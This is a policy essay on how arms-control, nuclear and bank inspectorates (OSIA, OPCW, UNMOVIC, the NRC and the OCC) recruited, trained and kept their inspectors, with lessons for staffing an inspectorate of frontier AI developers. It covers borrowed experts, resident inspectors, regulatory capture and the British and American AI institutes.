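Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. Both countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total, and to let the other side inspect their bases. The Americans had little practice at inspecting. According to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, part of a history of the inspections republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States carried out only one on-site inspection in 1987, of a military exercise. Under the INF Treaty it would have 60 days to visit about 130 sites.

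Reagan created the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) to do it. These are the main dates, mostly from the chronology that FAS reprints:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 1987 | A military task force starts planning |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders the creation of the agency |
| 8 February | About 40 staff start work in a vacant Coast Guard office |
| Mid-March | The agency has picked some 200 people, including 20 team leaders |
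| April onwards | Mock inspections at all 31 American sites |
| 1 June | The treaty takes effect |
| 1 July | First inspections in the Soviet Union |
| 29 August | End of the first round of inspections |

The first inspection came 24 weeks after Reagan's order. The agency was also lucky with the timing. FAS's *Critical Months, Intense Preparations* describes predictions that inspections might begin as early as 1 May, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 27 May.

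OSIA could move this quickly because the government already employed almost everyone it needed. FAS lists among them officers who had commanded or served in American missile units, former military attachés in Moscow, and sergeants trained as Russian linguists. The treaty freed some of these people by abolishing their units. Congress's auditors counted 16,701 authorised posts in the two units affected (GAO, *INF Treaty*, 1989), and OSIA needed only a small fraction of that number. It still had to request its staff one by one, and a naval officer had the job of getting the armed services to release more linguists and missile specialists.

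The treaty limited the list of approved inspectors to 200 and most teams to ten people, so the agency formed 20 teams of ten. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, said in a talk about a year into the work (*The INF Treaty*) that a lieutenant colonel or naval commander usually led the team, with a civilian official who knew the Soviet Union as deputy. The rest were missile operators, two linguists, and analysts who had studied Soviet missiles. Lajoie considered the leader more important than a specialist who had spent a dozen years on a single missile.

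Lajoie chose all 20 team leaders himself. Most had at least 15 years of service, an advanced degree and good Russian. Teams in the Soviet Union would be out of contact with Washington and would have to settle treaty disputes on the spot, and there was no time to write a full training programme. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," Lajoie recalled in FAS's *Setting Up An Agency*. Most recruits took one initial course, taught by the treaty's negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials. The linguists also took an intensive Russian course.

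The agency did most of its remaining training through mock inspections, which FAS's *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions* describes in detail. In early March, Lajoie asked a small group of officers to plan a rehearsal at every American site that Soviet inspectors would be allowed to visit. Shortly before the rehearsals began, two of his senior colonels recommended a delay, partly because several team leaders were not available. Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks.

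In a mock inspection, one American team played the Soviet inspectors and another escorted it. The mock inspectors spoke Russian, used the real site diagrams and followed the treaty's procedures, usually going over the whole site twice. Controllers then criticised both teams' work. By the end, nearly all the inspectors and escorts, apart from those who would guard factory gates, had been through at least one mock inspection.

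The rehearsals also trained people at the bases. Lajoie told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*, that security guards were the biggest problem because there were too many of them and they stood too close. Staff also practised what to do if a Soviet inspector asked to defect. Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, later said that the agency had needed to make its mistakes before the treaty took effect. He also learned that the agency had no aircraft or bases of its own and had to coordinate with those who did.

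Even after taking part in two mock inspections, Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, feared that she would not know the technical words. She told an interviewer whom FAS quotes that she needed fewer of them than she had expected.

The agency's teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the 60 days, or almost two a day. The chronology gives 133 inspections, probably because it counts each listed facility separately even where several shared a location. The pace was hard on staff, who normally worked 60 to 70 hours a week in the spring, and the agency soon found that it had far too few people in support and logistics. By late summer the teams were tired, and some people had been away from home for two or three months.

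*Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that an agency should identify and hire its inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and that it needs money before ratification. OSIA began work less than four months before its treaty took effect. GAO's figure assumes that recruits are already experts, so it is a minimum for a field with fewer of them.

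A treaty inspectorate can include contractors as well as officials. At the Votkinsk missile assembly plant in the Urals, up to 30 Americans watched the gates around the clock to check that no banned missiles left. Five OSIA officers supervised them and dealt with the Soviet side, while most of the others worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

Planners had expected the agency to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The DoD Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989) put its staff at about 200 and its operating budget at $40 million, which probably excludes military pay.

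The agency's later growth is a better guide to the staff and training such work needs when fewer people are already expert. It expanded to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, as the United States signed more treaties with inspections, according to Harahan in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Most linguists for the next treaty, on conventional forces in Europe, first took a 27-week Russian course, which was longer than the whole preparation for the INF inspections. Mock inspections remained the agency's main training method. From May 1991 to July 1992 its teams practised with 13 NATO allies at more than 50 sites, according to FAS, and one team leader found afterwards that the rehearsals had been very similar to the real inspections.

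OSIA succeeded, but its inspectors could visit only the 133 facilities on the treaty's list and look only for the missiles it covered. Lajoie said he could tell "with great certitude" what was happening at those sites, but that satellites and other intelligence, which covered the whole Soviet Union, were far more crucial to verification.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate, 1993–1998

The chemical weapons inspectors had to enter private factories in dozens of countries, where legal and illegal uses of a chemical are often hard to tell apart. Negotiators began considering the staff this would need long before they had a treaty. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) concluded that the resources were the hardest part to estimate, and that nobody could do so without trial inspections of existing facilities. Several governments then ran such trials at their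 own chemical plants, which also showed the negotiators which draft rules companies could accept. In 1990 Canada sent a quantitative study of the inspectorate to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the Geneva forum where states were negotiating the treaty. Finland followed in 1991 with a basic course for the analysts who would test samples.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. A preparatory commission in The Hague then had several years to design the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), hire its staff and write its manuals. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. The 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996, so the commission had six months' notice that its inspectors would have to be ready from 29 April 1997.

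The first class, Training Group A, began in January 1997 with 146 trainees and finished on 31 May. OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) reports that 32 trainees went home after the second of three modules to prepare for inspections in the United States in late June, while the other 114 continued to the third.

The commission had trained people without knowing which countries would join. Only citizens of member states could become inspectors, and 25 of the 146 trainees came from states that had not ratified. The director-general appointed 110 of the other 121 as inspectors and four as assistants, and kept the remaining seven on probation. The first course eventually produced 122 inspectors and four assistants, according to OPCW (1998). That total of 126 is five more than the number of initially eligible trainees, so presumably some of the other 25 were hired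 after their countries joined.

The OPCW needed at least 90 more trainees for Training Group B, and some of the skills it needed were scarce. It had already shortlisted 48 people from the chemical industry, but had only nine weapons and munitions specialists in reserve for 40 places and no applications from paramedics. The director-general warned member states that recruiting took a long time and asked them to circulate the vacancy notices.

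The notices asked for a degree and practical work in a chemical plant, with at least six years for the lower of two grades and ten for the higher. Work in sales, business management or government regulation did not count. Weapons specialists needed six years of experience with munitions and had to have handled chemical agents. Inspectors would earn between about $53,000 and $68,000 a year after tax, and trainees received 75% of their base salary plus a daily allowance.

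The OPCW advertised places in its second class in May 1997. More than 1,500 people applied, and about 80 from 37 countries started the course on 16 January 1998. The course took about 20 weeks, so recruits finished training about 13 months after the advertisement. IAEA recruits take about 15 or 16 months to reach the same point, so the OPCW, a new organisation with plenty of applicants, was only two or three months faster.

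Member states provided much of the teaching and the places to practise. In a speech published in Voorhoeve and Bustani's *Opening Ceremony for the Inauguration of OPCW Training Group B* (1998), the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, thanked 13 countries, including China, Russia and Switzerland, for offering to support the course. The Dutch defence college hosted the class, and a Dutch government-backed laboratory helped teach it. The OPCW had no chemical weapons or chemical plants of its own, so it depended on such offers just as the IAEA depends on access to nuclear sites. Most trainees had to pass a medical examination for work in protective suits.

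Kelle (1998) reports in *CWC Update* that the OPCW carried out 125 inspections between April and December 1997 and was on course for about 250 in 1998. But the inspectors' first training course soon proved too narrow. Most of the difficulties during inspections came from disagreements about what the convention meant, and Bustani concluded that inspectors needed training in the political as well as the technical side of their work. He wanted the second class to learn how to negotiate, how to avoid giving offence in an unfamiliar country, and how to keep secrets outside the office. An AI inspectorate staffed mainly by engineers would probably have the same problem, because a developer's lawyers will dispute what a rule covers more often than they dispute a count of chips.

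The OPCW's founders did not intend inspectors to make a career there. The preparatory commission agreed on three-year contracts, as OPCW records show, and member states later limited total service to seven years. An inspectorate that starts with two large classes suffers more from such a limit than the IAEA does, because members of the same class reach it together. The OPCW expected to have to train and hire about 40 new inspectors in 2004, around a fifth as many as in the two founding classes, and planned to split them into two groups (OPCW 2004). Not all of them were necessarily replacing people who had reached a limit. The programme for newcomers was also shorter than the original one, at 10 to 14 weeks, and consisted mostly of classroom lectures, with perhaps two to four weeks of practical training in member states.

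The inspectors whom the OPCW sent home were also hard to replace because, as countries destroyed their chemical weapons, fewer people had experience of handling them. When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in September 2013, the OPCW's Executive Council allowed the organisation to rehire, for short periods, inspectors whose contracts had recently expired, and they served as an unplanned reserve. The first team reached Damascus on 1 October, four days after the council's decision.

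### UNMOVIC, 2000–2003

The United Nations deliberately built a reserve of inspectors after an earlier inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), collapsed. The Security Council had created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM experts and mostly went on paying them. This let it put teams in Iraq within about two months and use people who had worked in their own countries' weapons programmes, whom it could not have afforded to hire.

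The arrangement also left those experts answering to both UNSCOM and their own governments. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying for the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to listen to Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. By then UNSCOM had withdrawn, shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and its inspectors never returned.

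Iraq was hiding things, and defenders of the old system could reasonably argue that UNSCOM would hardly have uncovered them without secret information and specialists that only a few governments had. But the reports harmed even the inspectors who had done nothing wrong. They gave Iraq a plausible reason to keep all inspectors out, and other governments a reason to doubt what the inspectors had found.

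The Security Council set up a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999 through resolution 1284. The resolution treated its staff as international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC paid them itself, out of revenue from Iraqi oil exports. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA for 16 years, took office as executive chairman in March 2000. He still wanted governments to give UNMOVIC intelligence, but insisted that it should give them none in return.

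Iraq refused to admit the new commission, so UNMOVIC had no work for a large permanent staff. It kept about 60 people at its headquarters in New York and trained a roster of outsiders, who returned to their jobs in laboratories, companies and ministries until they were needed. The first course ran for about a month in New York in the summer of 2000, and later ones took place in other countries, including France and Canada. Trainees studied the commission's legal powers, Iraq's past weapons programmes and inspection methods. They also studied Iraqi history and culture, since the resolution had called for cultural training. Specialists took further courses on particular kinds of weapons and practised at real facilities.

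By the autumn of 2002 the roster had more than 200 names. UNMOVIC then deployed in the following steps:

- On 16 September, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return.
- On 8 November, the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave the inspectors wider powers.
- On 25 November, a first group of fewer than 20 inspectors landed in Baghdad, including some from the IAEA.
- On 27 November, they began inspections.

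Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that UNMOVIC had gone from nothing to 260 staff in Iraq within two months, about 100 of them inspectors. The others flew helicopters, interpreted, guarded buildings or ran communications. The teams had already made about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Another training course was under way in Vienna, and Blix expected it to bring the roster to about 350 people. The commission would then have three or four trained people for every inspector in Iraq at the time of the briefing. It may never have wanted to send them all, but the ratio gives some idea of how large a roster needs to be when its members have other jobs.

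UNMOVIC carried out its first inspection nineteen days after the resolution, but it had been training inspectors for more than two years. The roster let it prepare while it had no legal access to Iraq, and cost much less than paying hundreds of inspectors to wait in New York.

Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that UNMOVIC had thrown away experience, although it did hire some of their colleagues. Many people on the roster worked for their home governments and would return to those jobs after the mission, even though the UN paid them and gave them orders during it. UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, so it is unknown whether the roster could have sustained inspections for years. The roster ended when the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007.

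### Experts, site lists and procedures for AI

The three organisations were fast because they could draw on existing experts, a list of sites to visit and written rules for what to do there. The table compares the three organisations on these points.

| | OSIA | OPCW | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first inspection | 24 weeks from the presidential order | About 5 months from the start of the first course | 19 days from the resolution, after more than 2 years of training |
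| Existing experts | Missile crews, attachés, military linguists | Chemical engineers, munitions specialists | Former UNSCOM staff, weapons scientists, industry |
| Sites | 133 facilities listed in the treaty | Facilities that member states declared | Sites known from earlier inspections, plus new ones |
| Procedure | Treaty protocols with exact measurements | Detailed annex to the convention | Security Council resolutions and UNSCOM's experience |

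AI differs most from these three cases in the supply of experts. Armies had paid for decades to train people who understood missiles and chemical weapons, and then had less use for them. No government has thousands of staff with experience of very large training runs whom it could reassign. Most people with that experience work at a few companies, which are still hiring. A law or treaty that stopped the largest training runs might free some engineers, as the INF Treaty freed missile crews, but the companies could move them to other work and would have good reason to. Less specialised jobs would be easier to fill, because governments already employ people who run public supercomputers, investigate fraud or examine goods at customs, and could lend them to a new inspectorate within months.

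If a government short of engineers borrowed some from AI companies, it would face a commercial version of UNSCOM's problem, because an engineer on leave from one developer would be reading a competitor's training logs. UNMOVIC's rules offer a partial answer. The inspectorate should pay the engineer's salary itself, forbid instructions from the employer, and accept information from the employer without giving any back. These rules do not change where the engineer expects to work afterwards, so the inspectorate would also need to decide which companies each person may inspect. The proposed reserves of AI experts would have the same weakness, as does any roster of outsiders.

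OSIA relied on lent staff throughout and had no such scandal. It openly worked for the United States, Soviet teams inspected American bases in return, and nobody expected either side's inspectors to be neutral. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's datacentres, they could use national teams in the same way. Each side would have to assume that the other's inspectors reported everything to their intelligence services, and would limit what those inspectors could see. An international body cannot work this way because it inspects on behalf of everyone.

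A list of AI datacentres would probably be good enough to start with, provided that somebody other than the site inspectors looked for what was missing. Large datacentres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land, power and cooling, and a government could require their owners to register them. But the INF inspectors were looking for missiles many metres long, while AI chips fit into ordinary crates, and a company can move a computing job between buildings without moving anything physical. Even in Iraq, after seven years of earlier inspections, 88 of the 411 sites that UNMOVIC visited had never been inspected before.

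An inspector could follow Avellar and Grunewald's steps for counting chips and checking serial numbers with little more training than an OSIA recruit had, but no comparable written procedure exists for judging a training log. Early on, OSIA had a single team of specialists measure one example of each type of missile, launcher and related equipment at the Soviet sites, and every other team used those figures as its standard. A few machine-learning engineers could similarly record how normal workloads look on each type of chip, so that less specialised inspectors could compare their findings with those records. The records would go out of date much sooner than OSIA's measurements.

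Governments can hold mock inspections before any of this is settled. OSIA started its rehearsals while the Senate was still debating the treaty, and Canada had argued that nobody could estimate the size of a chemical inspectorate without trials. A government could use its recruits' practice searches for hidden computing jobs at a public supercomputing centre as trials. It would learn how many people a visit takes and which of them had nothing to do, and it could use the mistakes to write the first version of the procedure.

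## Nuclear and bank inspectors stationed inside companies

Most of the inspectors described so far visit a site, write a report and leave. But in two American industries, officials work inside the same private company for years. Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have offices at every operating nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners have desks at the headquarters of the largest banks. They learn what a normal day looks like, which helps them notice when something changes. But they also get most of their information from people they see every day, and they may come to trust those people too much.

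### How the NRC came to station inspectors at every plant

In the early 1970s, American reactor inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. According to GAO's *Is It Working* (1979), they spent only about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating inspections. In June 1974 the government began a trial in which two inspectors moved close to the reactors and covered four sites between them. The trial ended in October 1976, the NRC's commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978, as the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists recounts in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

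The programme was already running when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The accident increased the demand for residents, but the NRC had 40 on site at the end of September 1979 instead of the 49 it wanted. It blamed administrative problems at the start of the programme and the diversion of staff to the accident response.

The NRC's next target was 157 inspectors at 86 sites by the end of September 1980, almost four times as many. By 30 November 1979 it had 57 in place and had selected another 60 for transfer. The word "transfer" suggests that the NRC was mostly moving its existing staff rather than hiring new inspectors. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, four years after the commissioners' decision and seven years after the start of the trial.

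The 1980 plan allotted 135 inspectors to 63 sites with operating reactors, or just over two each. The minimum is still two per plant after a March 2026 revision of the inspection programme, although the NRC expects routine inspection hours to fall by about 38%. Resident inspectors will also take over some work from specialists in the regional offices, and the commissioners told NRC staff to develop new training for this.

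### Qualifying as a resident inspector

The NRC trains inspectors in the law and regulatory process, technical expertise, inspection practice, and dealing with people, according to its *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023). Recruits can start the basic level, which combines courses with guided self-study, on their first day. The NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) includes units on enforcement, handling allegations from plant workers, and an inspector's objectivity and conduct.

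Future residents now train in three phases, called fundamental, basic and apprentice. After the first two, they take a site readiness assessment, and those who pass move to a plant as apprentices. Apprentices do a resident's basic tasks independently while learning the harder ones, according to the NRC. The programme also includes mentors, a practical assessment board and a procedure for reassessing trainees (NRC, *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal*, 2025). Qualified residents take refresher training every three years on their plant's type of reactor (NRC).

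New NRC inspectors have usually needed around two years to qualify fully. *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025), by the agency's independent inspector general (NRC OIG), cites an earlier review of a related speciality, inspectors who check plants' accounts of nuclear material. That review found that they can take more than two years to qualify, and that the NRC had few of them and no plan for qualifying more quickly. If a resident inspector takes two years to qualify and hiring takes another five months, the lead time is about two and a half years, although an apprentice is useful well before that.

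An agency also has to keep track of who has qualified. The auditors looked for proof of qualification for 148 staff, mostly reactor reviewers and security specialists. They found it for 85 in the NRC's two main record systems. Managers supplied proof for another 15 and said that 41 were still in training, but had no records for the remaining seven. Managers said they watched qualifications closely during hiring drives and less closely in between. In 2023 the inspector general had found a worse lapse, in which resident inspectors in the NRC's southeastern region were inspecting stores of spent fuel without the required qualification.

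### Vacancies and the limit on tours

The NRC's hiring process has eight steps and takes 148 days on average, according to FEDweek's report on a December 2024 audit. The audit described the agency as good at keeping staff, with turnover of 7.4%, but about a third of its employees could already retire (NRC OIG (2024)). At a Commission meeting in June 2025, during a hiring freeze, NRC staff forecast attrition of about 10.8% for that fiscal year. These rates cover the whole agency, and resident inspectors may leave more or less often. If 10% of inspectors leave each year and a replacement needs two years of training, an inspectorate of 100 must have about 20 people in training at all times to stay the same size.

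Resident posts are harder to fill than most. In a country with only a little over 50 operating plants, nine resident offices fell below the agency's staffing threshold in 2024 (NRC, 2025), and seven fell below 90% staffing in 2025 (NRC, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, 2026). One of the agency's commissioners explained in a vote on the subject that the posts were hard to fill because residents have to live near the plant and the limit on their tours forced them to move at least every seven years (NRC).

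The NRC set the seven-year limit in 1997 to keep inspectors impartial. In September 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten years, citing difficulty filling posts. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) also opened the posts to physical scientists as well as engineers, and let residents work from home for up to three years after a tour so they don't have to move immediately. In June 2026 the agency applied the ten-year limit to residents at nuclear fuel facilities, with extra guidance on objectivity (NRC (2026)).

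Staff who recommended the change argued that other safeguards would detect a loss of objectivity. They may be right, but the agency loosened an independence rule because it was short of people. Its inspector general had already criticised it for having two inconsistent versions of the rule, one strict and one with exceptions, which could create the appearance of a conflict of interest (NRC OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025)).

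### How a bank examiner earns a commission

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. When GAO reviewed it in 2019, it oversaw more than 1,300 institutions with $12 trillion in assets. Its examiners check whether a bank has enough capital, makes sound loans and follows the law. A new examiner starts as an assistant and works towards a commission, a licence from the head of the agency.

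An assistant examiner spends the first six to eight months in a training team that takes part in real examinations and meets bank managers, according to a 2013 OCC recruitment page. Each trainee then follows an individual plan of courses and supervised assignments for several years before taking the Uniform Commission Examination, an internal test. The OCC still uses this structure. Firsthand's careers guide *Bank Examiners* puts the total at five or more years of experience.

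A commissioned examiner can sign a bank's examination report (OCC) and lead an entire examination. It takes five years to train someone who can take responsibility for a judgement about a bank, but assistants do much of the work long before then. A government setting up an AI inspectorate would need both assistants and examiners-in-charge, and it could hire assistants much faster.

Examiners visit small banks for an examination and then leave. Those who examine the largest banks typically work at the bank's main office and travel about 30% of the time (OCC). Most of them are experienced, because they deal every day with bank staff who are experts in their own business (OCC). A resident team at a bank can include specialists in trading, lending, computer systems and other fields, whereas the two residents at a nuclear plant have to be generalists who call in specialists from the regional office.

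### Pay above the federal scale

Congress lets the bank regulators pay more than most of the government. After hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, in which it directed the regulators to consult one another and keep their pay and benefits comparable. The OCC can set salaries outside the general federal scale, and banks fund it through fees, so its payroll doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress. The general scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, but senior examiners and specialists at the bank regulators can earn more.

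Higher pay has not stopped examiners from leaving. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs. More of them left for private firms when banking was booming, and over time regulators stayed in government for shorter periods, especially the best educated. An AI inspectorate would start during a boom, when, on the same pattern, it would lose the most staff.

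An American bank regulator funded by fees may lose some of its income if it annoys its banks, because they can choose between a national and a state charter. A law on AI could avoid this problem by giving developers no choice of inspectorate.

### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic failed in May. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervised the other two. Both agencies published reviews of their own work that spring and summer.

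The FDIC concluded that poor management caused Signature Bank's failure, but also that the agency had never managed to properly staff a dedicated examination team for the bank between 2017 and 2023. It finished some planned reviews late and others not at all. Since 2020, about 40% of the posts for large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found a different problem at Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses, and when the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. But they tended to collect more evidence before acting, even when the problems were clear. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. Barr attributed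 part of this caution to a policy change from above, which staff understood as a demand for more proof and a lighter burden on banks. The Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

GAO later examined how the agencies escalate concerns. It found that the OCC generally followed its own procedures, and it criticised the FDIC for lacking some procedures that would tie managers' decisions to the evidence from examinations. One suggested safeguard was requiring managers to meet and consult examiners and other staff before deciding.

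Rapid growth was part of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and as it grew it moved to a new supervisory team, which applied stricter standards but needed time to get to know the bank. Frontier developers grow at least as quickly, and a legal threshold that brings a company under closer inspection would also transfer it to inspectors who had never worked with it.

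### Whether long presence makes inspectors deferential

The worry about resident inspectors is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's (GAO, *Large Bank Supervision*, 2017). This can happen without bribery. Inspectors rely on the company's staff to explain what they see, and they may hesitate to condemn a practice they accepted last year or to criticise company staff they like. The company is also an obvious next employer for them.

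The most direct evidence comes from the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve's New York branch, which asked Columbia Business School professor David Beim to find out why it had missed the risks behind the 2008 crisis. His confidential 2009 report, which later became public, described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the New York Fed. One employee told him that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen capture set in. The New York Fed stationed another examiner, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the following year. She released secret recordings that seemed to show similar caution. She said the New York Fed had dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding, which it denied.

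Beim's report draws on interviews at one institution, and it describes that institution's culture as much as the effect of working inside a bank. If capture happens within weeks, limiting postings to five or ten years would not prevent it.

Research on banking gives little support to the idea that examiners go easy on banks to get jobs there. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that moves out of regulation were more common in periods of strict enforcement, which suggests that banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors, who by law take turns examining the same banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. It linked the state supervisors' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to a lesser extent, to their resources, and found no sign that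 job prospects explained it. A state that wants to keep a large AI company would have a similar reason to be lenient, whoever its inspectors are.

A nuclear case supports the same conclusion. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had resident inspectors there. Its inspectors knew of boric acid deposits at the plant but did not recognise what they meant, and the company had given the agency inaccurate information. But when the NRC's inspector general investigated why the agency had let the reactor run past a proposed inspection deadline, he criticised headquarters, saying the cost of a shutdown to the company had strongly influenced it. The NRC's chairman disputed this. Moving the resident inspectors to another plant would not have changed the decision to let the reactor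 keep running.

The argument for resident inspectors, however, is that they see more. A regional inspector in the 1970s spent three-quarters of the working year away from the sites. Beim's evidence is a reason to check residents' judgement, but it doesn't show that occasional visitors would have done better, and they would have known less.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside review

Rotation limits the influence of any one employee. The OCC and the Federal Reserve move the officials who lead supervision of large banks every five years. The FDIC rotates its other examiners, but its case managers could stay with one bank indefinitely, as American Banker reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Regulators lose knowledge when inspectors rotate, and resident inspectors at remote nuclear plants also have to move home, which is why the NRC relaxed its limit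 on how long they can stay.

Under a 2004 American law, a senior examiner of a bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. This cooling-off period removes the immediate prospect of a job there. Regulators need records to apply such rules, but GAO found in 2017 that the Federal Reserve did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply its policies on staff moving between regulators and banks (CU Times' *GAO Releases First Regulatory Capture Report* (2017)). The FDIC had a process for reviewing the work of departing examiners but had not fully put it in place by 2020, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision*.

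Regulators can also move resident inspectors out of the company's offices. The OCC planned to do this with its examiners at large banks, but Comptroller Joseph Otting cancelled the plan in 2017 (American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*). The examiners would presumably have kept the same banks and contacts, so the move would have reduced their social contact with bank staff but left them about as dependent on the banks for information.

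In outside review, someone who doesn't work at the company checks the residents' findings. Regional inspectors do some of this at nuclear plants. Inspectors general and GAO review the agencies themselves, but an agency can reject their advice. The OCC appeared to disagree with five of the nine recommendations in GAO's 2019 review of capture (Reg Report's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019)). Reviewers can also clear people. For example, the NRC's inspector general investigated a claim that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings and did not substantiate it.

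### Resident inspection of a frontier developer

An important advantage of resident inspection at a frontier AI developer is that inspectors can watch a training run being planned, see which records staff keep, and ask about a change in the week it happens, instead of relying on the logs afterwards. Evaluators whom a company admits by agreement can do some of this, but they have no legal powers.

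Resident inspectors would need to be where people make decisions. A nuclear plant has a control room, but an AI developer's staff plan and launch training runs from ordinary offices, often for datacentres in other states or countries. An account on the systems where engineers review code, schedule jobs and record test results would help the residents more than a desk in the building. Other inspectors could visit the datacentres to count chips.

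The NRC's three-year refresher cycle would be far too slow for AI inspectors. A developer may change how it trains its models several times while a recruit is still qualifying, so an AI inspectorate would have to teach the lasting parts of the syllabus separately from the rest. Three of the NRC's four areas (law, inspection practice and dealing with people) change slowly and could have a fixed course and examination. The technical part would need short updates every few months, and the apprentice phase could begin early, since recruits would learn current methods mainly at the company.

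That dependence is also the greatest danger, because when a developer invents a method, only its own engineers can explain it, and an inspector has no textbook to check their explanation against. A bank examiner can compare one bank's loans with another's. Resident inspectors at different developers would need to compare notes through a central team that protects each company's secrets and has engineers who can tell when an explanation makes no sense. The NRC already splits work in a similar way for digital systems, using both staff and contractors for the cybersecurity inspections covered by NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

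Rotation would be harder than in banking because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an inspector who moves from one to another carries knowledge that the second would want. Two or three years at each company might be a sensible compromise, since technical knowledge ages quickly, with a few months in the central team between postings so that the most sensitive details go out of date. The small number of developers also makes cooling-off rules a problem. A year's ban from joining the company they inspected would rule out one of very few employers for a machine-learning engineer, and some would refuse the post because of it. The state could pay them during that year, which would be a small expense compared with losing the recruit.

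The hardest lesson to apply comes from Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors saw the problems but kept gathering evidence. In seven months, a developer can train a model, release it and start on the next. An inspectorate could set deadlines in advance, so that a serious finding left open for, say, 30 days goes automatically to a senior official, who must either restrict the training run or give written reasons for letting it continue. Resident inspectors would then not have to decide when to confront the people they work beside.

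## The British and American AI institutes since 2023

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body whose staff would test the most advanced AI models. Both depended on the voluntary cooperation of the same few companies. Three years later the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The American one has $10 million a year, has been renamed twice and has no permanent director. Neither employs inspectors, but a government that wanted some would probably look to the institutes first for people who understand frontier models.

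### How the British institute grew

In the spring of 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, a temporary team inside an existing department, with an initial £100 million. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce needed no new law, and the government could draw on officials who had built emergency programmes before. The taskforce's head of safety, for example, had worked on the response to COVID-19 and on support for displaced Ukrainians, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor.

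The British institute kept its initials, AISI, when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

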